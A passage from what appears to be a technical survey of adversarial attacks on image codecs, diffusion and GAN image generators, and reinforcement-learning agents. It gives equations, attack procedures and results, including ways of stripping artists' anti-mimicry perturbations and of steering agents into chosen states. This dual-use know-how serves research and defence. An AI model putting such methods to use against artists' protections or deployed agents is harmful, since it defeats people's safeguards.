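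A codec is supposed to reproduce its input, so the sender can decode the file before sending it and compare the result with the original. If the picture is wrong or the file is too big, the sender can fall back on an older format. The defender of a classifier can't make the same check because they don't know the true label.

Liang, Pun and Lin use the same fact to repair the code. Before compression, their defence takes one gradient step on the input picture to lower the file size and the reconstruction error. They tested it with adaptive attacks, including one that computed exact gradients through the defence. Against attacks on picture quality, the defence raised the average PSNR from 9.9 to 25 decibels. Files were still large, at 11.6 to 11.8 bits per pixel on average, although on one codec the figure fell from 14.3 to between 1.1 and 1.3. They also tested the defence against attacks with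 a chosen target picture, but in those tests the attacker didn't know about it.

An attacker can also use a codec to attack the software that reads its output. Bychkov and colleagues found that attacks on picture quality mostly had little effect on image classification. When Liang and colleagues targeted the classifier through the codec, its accuracy fell to 0.4 per cent, and the defence raised it only to 28 per cent.

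### Protecting pictures from image generators

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means that it generates and edits pictures in the code space of a VAE. To edit a photograph, the encoder turns it into a code $z_0$, and the program mixes in random noise $\xi$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\;\xi.$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ increases, so a larger $t$ keeps less of the photograph. A second network, the denoiser, then removes the noise in steps, guided by a text prompt. The decoder turns the result into a picture. To imitate an artist's style, someone can also fine-tune the model on the artist's work, which passes through the same encoder.

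The "attacker" here is the artist, or the person in the photograph, who perturbs the picture before publishing it. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (Xue, Liang and colleagues, 2023) sorts the protection tools by the loss they use. Glaze and the version of PhotoGuard that needs less computation use a latent attack, like the one Kos and colleagues tried on digits, which pulls the picture's code towards that of a decoy picture. In Glaze the decoy has a different artistic style, and extra terms make the perturbation smoother. AdvDM maximises the denoiser's error in predicting the noise, and Mist combines the two approaches.

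An artist can't know what prompt a copier will type, so it helps to attack only the encoder, whose output doesn't depend on the prompt. *PID* (2024) disturbs both the mean and the variance of the encoder's distribution, and it needs much less memory than methods that run the denoiser.

### Is the encoder or the denoiser the weak part?

Most of the evidence points to the encoder as the weak point. Xue and colleagues found that protective perturbations could change the encoder's code about ten times as much as the picture, measured on a common scale. When they encoded a protected picture and decoded it without using the denoiser, the output had the same blur or odd patterns as the edited pictures. When they attacked the code directly, with a budget nearly ten times the pixel budget, the denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well.

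*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports a similar result for fine-tuning. PGD became much less effective when it altered the codes directly and so could not use the encoder's gradients. *CAT* (2025) examined nine protection methods and found that all of them distorted the codes.

A weak encoder does not guarantee lasting protection, though. *VOID* (2026) argues that the encoder branch that computes the mean dampens protective perturbations, and that the added noise then masks much of what remains. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the protective signal falls to about 0.2 of its original strength by step 700. The noise formula also shrinks the picture's code, but the denoiser can fill in missing picture content from what it learned in training, and nothing in that training leads it to restore the perturbation.

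### How well does protection last?

The artist has to act first and can't update copies already online, while the copier can wait for better tools. For example, the copier can purify the picture by running it through a model that removes noise. Some purifiers are diffusion models that work directly on pixels and have no VAE encoder, so a perturbation designed to survive them has to fool a denoiser, which is more robust than a VAE encoder.

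Copiers can now remove protections with ordinary image generators instead of a specialised purifier. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to four open models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the newer FLUX, and to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with prompts such as "Denoise this image". This removed a wide range of protections in eight case studies, which covered Mist, watermarks and a tool against face editing with GANs. It also beat the specialised removal methods in all four studies that included one. A user study on Mist found that the cleaned pictures were of high quality and kept the expected style.

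Newer and larger models removed protection better, so a picture that is safe today may not stay safe. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to build perturbations that would survive their own denoiser, using two protection schemes, and failed both times. Their failure is somewhat surprising, because the open models they used have encoders of their own that an artist could attack. The added noise may explain the failure. In four of the studies, however, they report the best of eight prompt settings, and a copier who can't measure success might choose a worse one.

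There is less evidence on plain resizing and cropping. Either might disrupt a perturbation tuned to exact pixel positions, but the closest result from Pleimling and colleagues concerns a watermark called VINE. It had looked promising against their denoisers, but cropping away 0.7 per cent of the picture destroyed it.

### Training a robust encoder

The copier can also leave the picture alone and replace the encoder. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, made such an encoder, SRL-VAE, by adversarial training. They started from Stable Diffusion's VAE, kept the decoder fixed and adjusted the encoder's weights $\theta$ to solve

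$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(D(E_\theta(x+\delta)),\, x\big) + \alpha\big(\|\mu - \mu_0\|_2^2 + \|\log\sigma^2 - \log\sigma_0^2\|_2^2\big).$$

Here $E_\theta$ is the encoder, $D$ the decoder, and $\ell$ combines squared error with LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference. The inner maximisation uses ten PGD steps per picture, with a budget of 8 brightness levels. The term weighted by $\alpha$ keeps the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ for the clean picture close to the original encoder's values, $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$. Without it, the existing denoiser might receive codes unlike those it was trained on. Training took 5,000 steps on 100,000 pictures.

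With SRL-VAE, reconstructions of clean pictures improved on most measures, although robustness usually reduces quality somewhat. On the COCO photographs, PSNR rose from 23.7 to 24.5 decibels. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures and is lower for a closer match, fell from 8.8 to 7.9. LPIPS worsened slightly, from 0.14 to 0.15. Lee and colleagues compared SRL-VAE with the original encoder, not with one fine-tuned for the same time on clean pictures, so some of the gain may come from the extra training time rather than from adversarial training.

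The effect on protection tools was much larger. Lee and colleagues edited 100 pictures with and without protection, and measured how much protection changed the result. A higher CLIP similarity means that the content of two pictures is more alike.

| Protection | FID, original encoder | FID, SRL-VAE | CLIP similarity, original encoder | CLIP similarity, SRL-VAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PhotoGuard | 221 | 68 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
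| Mist | 146 | 61 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Glaze | 86 | 57 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

FID is imprecise with only 100 pictures, but both measures moved in the same direction for every tool. Lee and colleagues count this as robustness, but an artist would lose protection. The conflict is hard to avoid because the training objective doesn't depend on who added the perturbation or why. A developer who hardens an encoder against malicious pictures therefore also weakens PhotoGuard.

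These results are weak evidence that SRL-VAE would withstand a determined attacker. Lee and colleagues tested existing protection tools but reported no attack optimised against SRL-VAE. Even such an attack could miss weaknesses, as Ramanaik and colleagues found with other autoencoders. The test is realistic, however, for pictures already online, because their perturbations were made for older encoders. An artist might fool SRL-VAE with a new perturbation, but it would protect only pictures not yet published, and only until copiers changed encoders again.

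## How can a GAN be attacked if its input is random noise?

A generator that starts from random noise gives an attacker little to perturb, so most attacks on GANs work in other ways. If a service accepts latent codes from its users, an attacker can submit one that produces a picture the generator was not meant to make. Many GANs also take an image as input, and a small change to that image can ruin the output. Even a generator that takes only noise can be used to edit photographs. The editing starts with a search for a latent code that reproduces the photograph, and an attacker can mislead that search by making small changes to the photograph.

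An attack on a classifier alters an input that somebody else relies on, but the user of a plain GAN draws the latent code $z$ themselves. Even if an attacker changed the code slightly to $z + \delta$, the output $G(z + \delta)$ would be no more wrong than $G(z)$, because the user had no particular picture in mind.

### Codes that produce the wrong kind of picture

Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, dropped the idea of a small change and let the attacker choose the whole code. Sun and colleagues describe this as the first attack of its kind on a GAN's generator, and it is the source of their example of a portrait generator that produces shoes. The attacker picks a target picture $x_t$ unlike anything in the training data and solves

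$$\min_z \; d\big(x_t, G(z)\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \omega_i \big(\mu_i - \hat\mu_i(z)\big)^2$$

by gradient descent from a random starting code. The distance $d$ is usually the mean squared error. The sum is there because Pasquini and colleagues assumed that the service would reject codes that don't look random. It compares the moments of the prior, $\mu_i$, with the same moments calculated over the coordinates of $z$, and the weights $\omega_i$ set how much each mismatch counts. For a standard Gaussian prior the first four moments are 0, 1, 0 and 3.

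The attacked GANs were small convolutional networks that produce 32-by-32-pixel pictures. The 128 targets came from four other datasets, including faces, shoes and handwritten characters from many alphabets. The table gives the typical error in brightness levels out of 255, calculated from the reported mean squared errors for a Gaussian prior.

| Generator's training data | Code with 100 coordinates | Code with 512 coordinates |
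| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 26 | 15 |
| SVHN house numbers | 35 | 25 |
| MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds | 64 | 53 |

The first two generators produced recognisable copies of the targets, but the third failed. Pasquini and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the training pictures, since a generator that has learned only digits on plain backgrounds has fewer shapes and textures to combine. A longer code also helps the attacker. With conditional GANs, the attack worked for every class even when the service fixed the class and the attacker controlled only the code, although the errors were larger.

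Between 99 and 100 per cent of the forged codes passed the service's check, a standard statistical test at the 5 per cent level. The test rejects about 5 per cent of genuine codes by design, so the forged codes looked more typical than real ones. A defender might therefore do better to flag codes whose moments match the prior too closely. The test result also doesn't depend on the order of the coordinates, so shuffling a genuine code leaves it unchanged, although the generator will usually turn the shuffled code into a different picture.

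The attack requires the generator's weights, which is realistic because many applications run the model in the user's browser or use a published one. Pasquini and colleagues had in mind a website that turns users' codes into pictures and then stores or shares them. An attacker could make it display pornographic or offensive images, much as one can plant a malicious script in a badly secured web page. The attacker must already have the target picture, and gains only the ability to make it appear on somebody else's site as the output of somebody else's model. The owner can prevent this by sampling the codes on the server, or by checking the finished pictures, as Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge.

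### Breaking a face edit

GANs that edit images are easier to attack, because they have an input in the ordinary sense. Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, used this to protect people whose photographs others might manipulate. As with the tools that protect pictures from Stable Diffusion, the "attacker" is the person in the photograph. If $c$ is the edit that a manipulator asks for, such as blond hair or a smile, the perturbation solves

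$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(G(x + \delta, c),\; G(x, c)\big),$$

so the edited picture ends up as far as possible from the edit the manipulator would otherwise have got. Ruiz and colleagues counted a disruption as successful if the mean squared error between the two outputs was at least 0.05, at which point the damage was very noticeable. Some of their average errors exceed 1, so pixel values must run from −1 to 1, and a budget of 0.05 is then about 6 brightness levels.

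| Model and task | Budget | One gradient-sign step | 20 gradient-sign steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarGAN, hair colour, age and gender | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| pix2pixHD, street scenes from label maps | 0.05 | 96% | 100% |
| CycleGAN, horses and zebras | 0.05 | 21% | 100% |
| CycleGAN, photographs to Monet paintings | 0.05 | 22% | 100% |
| GANimation, facial expressions | 0.05 | 0% | 35% |
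| GANimation, facial expressions | 0.1 | 2% | 94% |

GANimation is probably harder to disrupt because it produces a mask that marks which parts of the face to replace, and copies the rest from the input. The success measure may also understate the damage, since it averages over the whole picture and a ruined mouth covers only a small part of it.

Ruiz and colleagues also adapted the latent attack of Kos and colleagues to StarGAN, targeting each of the network's 11 intermediate layers in turn. Attacking the most effective layer gave a mean squared error of 0.82, compared with 1.37 for attacking the output, so the output seems the better target here for an attacker who only wants to spoil the picture.

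A person who posts a photograph doesn't know which edit a manipulator will choose. On GANimation, a perturbation made for the wrong edit succeeded 46 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for one made for the right edit. Cycling through all the possible edits, one per gradient step, raised the rate to 76 per cent, surprisingly higher than when the edit was known. Perhaps the changing objective keeps the search from getting stuck, in which case a better attack could also exceed 69 per cent for a known edit. Ruiz and colleagues also tried the opposite, using a perturbation to make the model return the photograph unedited. This reduced the mean squared difference between input and output from 0.02 to less than 0.0001.

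The manipulator can fight back by blurring the photograph first or by making the GAN robust. Ruiz and colleagues adapted adversarial training to GANs in two ways. One perturbs only the generator's input. The other also perturbs the pictures that the discriminator judges, so that the loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x + \delta_1)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(x + \delta_2, c) + \delta_3)\big)\big].$$

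They tested both on StarGAN with ten steps of PGD and full knowledge of the defence.

| Defence | Disrupted | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 0.98 |
| Blur | 89% | 0.13 |
| Adversarial training, generator only | 95% | 0.19 |
| Adversarial training, generator and discriminator | 88% | 0.14 |
| Generator and discriminator, plus blur | 37% | 0.06 |

The errors fell by a factor of five or more, although the success rates make most of these defences look nearly useless. Ten steps is a short attack, so the 37 per cent is better read as a minimum. Blur is much more effective if the person protecting the photograph doesn't know about it. If they do, they can compensate by cycling through many kinds of blur while they optimise the perturbation, just as they cycle through edits. Cycling through blurs doesn't prepare them for stronger cleaning methods, such as the off-the-shelf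 image generators that Pleimling and colleagues tested.

### Hidden signals in CycleGAN

CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of picture, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without matched pairs. It trains a network $F$ that turns a photograph into a map and a network $G$ that turns a map into a photograph. Two discriminators check that the results look realistic. A further term, the cycle-consistency loss, requires a picture to survive the round trip:

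$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|.$$

A map contains less information than a photograph. Yet Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that converting a photograph to a map and back restored details that were not visible in the map, such as a pattern of black dots on a roof that appeared in the map as solid grey. They found that $F$ had learned to encode these details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern that $G$ had learned to decode. Adding random noise to the map with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction.

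A network that responds to such faint patterns is easy to attack. Chu and colleagues started from an ordinary map $y_0$ and minimized $\|G(y) - x^*\|$ by gradient descent to find a map that $G$ would turn into a chosen photograph $x^*$. This worked from virtually any starting map, and the altered map looked the same as the original. They contrast this with the early attacks on VAEs, which needed visible changes.

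The vulnerability comes from the training loss. Minimising $\|G(F(x)) - x\|$ over $F$ is nearly the same problem as the attacker's, so the loss in effect trains $F$ to produce adversarial examples for $G$. It also trains $G$ to respond to them. As training went on, the attacker needed smaller and smaller changes.

*Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) calls this a self-adversarial attack and tries two defenses. The simpler defense adds random noise to the intermediate picture during training, which replaces the photograph's half of the loss with $\|G(F(x) + \text{noise}) - x\|_1$ and drowns out any faint pattern. The other adds a "guess" discriminator, which receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and has to identify which is which. This test alone gives no advantage to a suspiciously accurate reconstruction, but small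 flaws become easier to detect when the discriminator can compare two versions of the same scene.

They tested both on aerial photographs and on street scenes from a video game, which CycleGAN translated into maps of labelled regions. Noise sensitivity is how much the reconstruction changes when random noise is added to the intermediate picture, summed over a range of noise levels. The rounding penalty is the extra reconstruction error when each pixel of the intermediate picture is rounded to the nearest colour used in real maps, which removes most of the hidden pattern. Lower values are better for both measures.

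| Training | Noise sensitivity, street scenes | Noise sensitivity, aerial photographs | Rounding penalty, street scenes | Rounding penalty, aerial photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary CycleGAN | 447 | 251 | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| With noise | 94 | 222 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| With guess discriminator | 213 | 235 | 11.4 | 7.5 |

Translation quality also improved slightly, so robustness didn't reduce accuracy in this case. But noise sensitivity improved only a little on aerial photographs, the kind of data that Chu and colleagues had attacked. Bashkirova and colleagues measured the effect of random noise, not of an optimised perturbation, so it is unclear how well either defence would work against Chu and colleagues' attack.

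### Searching for the code of an existing picture

GAN inversion means finding a latent code from which a trained generator reproduces a given picture. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, describe it as a way to edit real photographs with generators such as StyleGAN, which otherwise only produce faces of people who don't exist. The usual method is the same search that Pasquini and colleagues used, generally with a loss that compares the pictures' features as well as their pixels. A faster version trains an encoder to guess the code and starts the search from that guess. The editor can then add a fixed vector to the code to change the picture, for example to put glasses on the face.

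Inversion thus gives a noise-only generator an image input after all, and the person in the photograph can perturb that image. Li, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *UnGANable*, did so with altered photographs that they call cloaks. Their main difficulty was that inversion by search is a long procedure with no convenient gradient. They therefore trained a substitute encoder $E_s$ on pictures from the manipulator's generator, for which they knew the correct codes, and solved

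$$\max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty < \varepsilon} \; \kappa\, \mathcal{L}\big(E_s(\hat x), z_x\big) + (1 - \kappa)\, \mathcal{L}\big(\phi(\hat x), \phi(x)\big).$$

Here $z_x$ is the code found for the original photograph $x$, $\phi$ is a network that extracts features from a picture, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how different its two arguments are. The number $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, balances the two aims. Someone who doesn't know which generator the manipulator will use can drop the left-hand term and disturb only the features.

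Li and colleagues tested the cloaks on four GANs, including two versions of StyleGAN, and report that the cloaks outperformed 13 simpler ways of distorting a picture. They also tried four countermeasures. Smoothing the cloaked picture and running the inversion for longer each helped the manipulator slightly. The initial tests were hard for the cloaks because they used faces that the GANs had generated themselves, which are easier to invert than photographs. However, Li and colleagues considered only inversion to the original noise vector. StyleGAN first converts that vector to an intermediate code, which a manipulator could search for instead.

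Inversion may also help reveal what a GAN has learned. *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network* (Creswell and Bharath, 2018) used the reconstruction error to identify which features of a dataset a GAN can model. However, a low error is limited evidence of what the GAN has learned, because Pasquini's results show that a generator can reproduce pictures it would never produce by chance.

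### Defense-GAN

The most prominent attempt to use inversion for security protects a classifier rather than a GAN. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a GAN on clean pictures and passed every input through it before classification. For an input $x$, the defence looks for

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

and gives the classifier $G(z^*)$ in place of $x$. The idea is that the generator can produce only clean-looking pictures, so the closest one should keep the digit and lose the perturbation. The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting codes and keeps the best result. More steps are not always better, because a long enough search starts to reproduce the perturbation as well.

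Samangouei and colleagues reported that on MNIST, a one-step gradient-sign attack with a budget of 0.3 cut one classifier's accuracy from 99.7 to 21.7 per cent, and that Defense-GAN restored it to 98.8 per cent. They argued that the search protects the defence because a white-box attacker has to backpropagate through all 200 steps.

Their own figures gave reason for doubt. They also ran black-box attacks, in which the attacker applied the same one-step method with the same budget to a substitute classifier. The table gives each classifier's accuracy with Defense-GAN, using the lower of two substitutes' results for the black-box attacks.

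| Classifier | MNIST, white-box | MNIST, black-box | Fashion-MNIST, white-box | Fashion-MNIST, black-box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 98.8% | 91.4% | 87.9% | 47.9% |
| B | 95.6% | 88.4% | 62.9% | 37.2% |
| C | 98.9% | 92.2% | 89.6% | 48.7% |
| D | 98.0% | 91.6% | 87.5% | 40.1% |

Black-box attacks did more damage than white-box attacks in every row, which is one of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed. Samangouei and colleagues blamed the low black-box figures for Fashion-MNIST on the large perturbation budget, but the white-box attacks had the same budget. Athalye and colleagues pointed to another sign, which was that a stronger white-box attack with no limit on the size of the change still fooled the best-defended classifier less than 5 per cent of the time.

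To get past the defence on MNIST, Athalye and colleagues first asked whether the generator really produces only harmless pictures. They searched directly over latent codes for a picture $G(z)$ that was close to the original but that the classifier got wrong:

$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell\big(G(z)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier is wrong and $c$ is a weight. This avoids the 200-step search, because the gradient passes through the generator only once. It succeeded every time. The average change was only 1.46 times what it took to fool the unprotected classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave such a picture as it is, since the generator can already produce it, and the classifier would then get it wrong.

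The real Defense-GAN partly resisted the first attack because its search is imperfect and stops at a slightly different picture, which the classifier often gets right. Athalye and colleagues therefore made a second attack, which computes the gradient as if the search left the picture unchanged. This cut the accuracy to 55 per cent, well below the reported figures but far from a complete break.

In *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017, revised 2019), Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues broke Defense-GAN almost completely. They searched over latent codes, as in the first attack, but added random noise to $G(z)$ before classification and averaged over 100 draws. The resulting picture has to fool the classifier even if Defense-GAN's search ends somewhere nearby. Accuracy fell to 3 per cent with the search settings that Athalye and colleagues had used, and to 5 per cent with the original ones. The allowed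 change had an $\ell_2$ norm of about 4, which is visible but less than half the 8.4 that a one-step attack with a budget of 0.3 can reach.

Replacing the search with a trained encoder makes the defence faster. *Invert and Defend* (2019) takes this approach and reports much better protection than Defense-GAN. But an encoder gives a white-box attacker a direct gradient, and Jalal and colleagues note that two earlier defences with differentiable cleaning steps had already been broken.

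The attack on Defense-GAN may be more useful than the defence. Jalal and colleagues also used a VAE's decoder as the generator and searched for pairs of codes that give nearly identical pictures but different labels. They then trained a classifier on these pairs as well as on ordinary adversarial examples. On MNIST, its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5 was 96 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for ordinary adversarial training. With a budget of 2.5, the figures were 95 and 76 per cent. The one-point drop is a little suspicious, since a larger budget should help an attacker more than that and these figures come from PGD alone.

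### GAN training in current image generators

Most of these experiments used GANs from 2015 to 2020, but some fast image generators still use GAN training. To speed up a diffusion model, developers train a copy to do in one or two steps what the original does in many, and they often use a discriminator to keep the results sharp. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) calls GAN losses "widely used" for this purpose. The discriminator is commonly a frozen copy of the diffusion model with small trainable parts on top.

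Most such methods combine the GAN loss with others, as *ImageRAGTurbo* (2026) does to generate images in one step. *ROAD* (2026) uses only the GAN loss. Its one-step version of SDXL, a large model in the Stable Diffusion family, reached an FID of 11.03, better than all the methods it was compared with. *Towards One-step Causal Video Generation via Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2025) uses discriminators to train a video generator that needs only a few steps.

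These models start from noise, like a plain GAN, but they also take a text prompt. Latent-code attacks should take less computation on a one-step generator than on an ordinary diffusion model, because the attacker has to carry the gradient through one step instead of dozens. It is harder to predict whether the attacks would work. Pasquini and colleagues found that longer codes help the attacker, and SDXL's noise has 65,536 coordinates for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture, compared with at most 512 in their experiments. But each of SDXL's coordinates has to account for 48 pixel values, compared with 6 in their most favourable case. They also found that GANs built from residual blocks resisted the attack even when trained on varied pictures. They suspected this design was responsible but didn't test why.

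Attacks through an input image are more likely to carry over to fast generators. If a fast generator edits photographs and still uses Stable Diffusion's encoder, a perturbation that works against the encoder should still distort the code that the generator receives, however many steps follow.

### Open questions for GANs

There is no agreed definition of an attack on an unconditional generator. Pasquini and colleagues define it as an input code that looks like a typical draw from the prior but produces a picture that is very unlikely under the real data. A code can look typical even if users would almost never draw one like it. Suppose an unwanted picture appears only if each of 100 coordinates lies within 0.1 of a particular value. Even if all those values are at the prior's peak, the chance of drawing such a code is about 1 in $10^{110}$. No user will get that picture by accident, so the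 attack matters only where an attacker can supply the code. A definition based on how often harmful pictures appear in ordinary use would measure a different risk, and a generator could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Neither definition covers a generator with a backdoor, where the attacker plants the link between code and picture during training.

The role of the discriminator is also unsettled. Sun and colleagues mark attacks on its input as not applicable, although they also describe discriminators as equivalent to classifiers. The label makes sense if the developer discards the discriminator after training, but not if they keep it to detect fakes. Even a discarded discriminator has in effect been attacked during training, because the generator learns by following the discriminator's gradient towards pictures that it classifies as real. Chu and colleagues warn that GANs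 in general might exploit adversarial examples in this way, as CycleGAN does. If so, some of what a generator learns may be faint patterns that make the discriminator accept a picture but mean nothing to a viewer. Attacking the discriminator without the generator would directly test whether one built from a frozen diffusion model is harder or easier to fool like this.

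## Can small changes in what it observes make a reinforcement-learning agent fail?

Small changes in what an agent observes can make it fail. In Atari games, changing each pixel by one brightness level or less can drop an agent's score from perfect to the worst possible. Small errors in sensor readings can make a simulated walking robot go backwards. In the most damaging attacks, the attacker plans ahead, and an attacker can learn these attacks by reinforcement learning. Nearly all of these results come from simulators in which the attacker rewrites every observation, which few attackers could do outside a simulator.

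### Attacking every frame

The gradient sign method needs a true label, but nobody has labelled the right action for each frame of a video game. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) instead used the action the agent rated highest, assuming that a well-trained agent usually chooses well. If $a^*$ is that action for observation $x$, the attacker changes $x$ to increase the loss $-\log \pi(a^*|x)$. A DQN agent has no action probabilities, and a tiny change to the picture usually doesn't change its choice of action, so the gradient is almost always zero. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the Q-values to probabilities to compute the attack, without changing how the agent chose its actions.

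The attacks targeted agents trained by DQN and by two algorithms that learn a policy directly, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). Each agent received the last four frames as 84-by-84-pixel greyscale images, with brightness from 0 to 1. Changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. All three kinds of agent were vulnerable, but the DQN agents were the most so, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

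A budget of 0.001 is a quarter of one brightness level out of 255, so saving the attacked frame as an 8-bit image would erase the attack. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) let each pixel change by up to one level and attacked a DQN agent with ten steps of PGD. The agent's average score fell from 21 to −21 in Pong, the highest and lowest scores possible. It fell from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist.

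Huang and colleagues also tested attacks that limited the total change across all pixels instead of the change to each one. The network takes four frames, or 28,224 pixel values, as input, so an average change of 0.001 lets the attacker turn about 28 pixels from black to white. In Pong, the changed pixels formed a fake ball below the real one. For the same average change, this kind of attack lowered scores the most, although a person watching the screen could notice it.

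Perturbations made for a substitute agent did less damage than white-box ones, and less still when the substitute had been trained with a different algorithm. They still lowered the score significantly in most games. Attacks that changed a few pixels by a large amount lost almost none of their effect when transferred. This may be because a fake ball misleads any agent that follows the ball, however it was trained. Kos (2017) independently found in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* that the gradient sign method fools an A3C agent in Pong.

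### Choosing the moment

Each changed action costs the agent the gap in Q-value between the action it would have taken, $a_t$, and the one it took, $a'_t$. Over a whole episode, the loss of expected return is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - Q^\pi(s_t,a'_t)\big)\Big],$$

where the average runs over the states that the agent reaches under attack. Without discounting, one changed action at a gap of 5 does as much harm as fifty at a gap of 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and fifty changes in a row, the small ones add up to only about 4. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed should wait for the large gap.

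Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a simple rule for this. The attacker computes how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite,

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a|s) - \min_a \pi(a|s),$$

and attacks only when $c(s)$ exceeds a threshold. The perturbation, of less than two brightness levels per pixel, then pushes the agent towards its least favourite action. In Pong, the preference is weak while the ball is far away and strong when it nears the paddle. Across five Atari games, attacking about a quarter of the time steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them.

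The rule is only a rough guide to harm. For DQN, Lin and colleagues convert Q-values to probabilities. With two actions, a Q-value gap of 0.1 gives $c = 0.05$, a gap of 5 gives 0.99, and a gap of 50 gives 1.00, so $c$ barely differs between a serious moment and a disastrous one. For A3C, the rule measures the agent's confidence, and an agent can be confident about a choice that barely matters.

### Luring an agent to a chosen state

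Lin and colleagues' "enchanting attack" tries to bring the agent to a particular state, such as a collision with an obstacle. It first plans a route to the target as if the attacker controlled the agent:

1. A video-prediction network forecasts the screen that would follow from a given sequence of actions.
2. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final screens are closest to the target, and draws new sequences that resemble those.
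3. The attacker perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence.
4. After the agent moves, the attacker plans again from the new state, in case the perturbation failed.

In three of the five games, this attack brought the agent to the target more than 70 per cent of the time when the target was up to 40 steps away. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the forecasts were poorer. The targets were states that a random sequence of actions had reached, so the attacker knew they were reachable. An attempt counted as a success if the final screen was close to the target screen in pixel distance. Two screens with the same background can be close even if the agent is in the wrong place, so the successes may include some attempts that narrowly missed the target.

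### The state-adversarial decision process

These early attacks came without a theory of how much damage an attacker could do at most. Zhang and colleagues supplied one in 2020 with the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds one element to the usual description of an environment, a set $B(s)$ of the false observations that the attacker may show when the true state is $s$. Usually $B(s)$ contains everything within the perturbation budget. At each step the attacker picks a false state $\hat{s}$ from $B(s)$, the agent chooses an action as if $\hat{s}$ were true, and the environment moves on from the real $s$. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the return under the worst possible attacker satisfies

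$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

The false state appears only in the policy, because the attack has no effect except through the agent's choice of action.

When an attacker can alter what the agent observes, the best policy may need randomness, which is never necessary in an ordinary decision process. Suppose the attacker can make two states look like each other, and the right action in one is the wrong action in the other. An agent with a fixed rule then chooses wrongly in both, while an agent that picks between the two actions at random is right half the time whatever the attacker shows it. Zhang and colleagues also proved that there may be no best policy among those that use only the current observation, because doing better in one state can require doing worse in another.

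They also bounded the damage. The loss of return is at most

$$2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\,D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step and $D$ is the largest change (in total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1) that the attacker can cause in the agent's action probabilities. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front of $D$ is about 19,800 $R_{\max}$. No two returns can differ by more than 200 $R_{\max}$ anyway, so the bound says something new only if $D$ is below about 0.01. It is a reason to train agents whose actions change little under attack, but it rarely gives a useful guarantee by itself.

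### Why the strongest attack has to be learned

The minimum in the equation for $V(s)$ depends on later values of $V$, so the best false observation depends on what the attacker can do next. An attacker who always causes the most immediate harm may overlook a mistake that does little harm at first but leads the agent into a much worse situation.

The attacker faces a sequence of choices with delayed consequences, which is a reinforcement-learning problem. From the attacker's side, a trained agent with fixed weights is just part of the environment. The attacker's action is the false observation, and the attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, turned this into an attack that later work calls SA-RL:

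1. A neural network receives the true state and proposes a perturbation.
2. The program clips the perturbation to the budget and shows the result to the agent.
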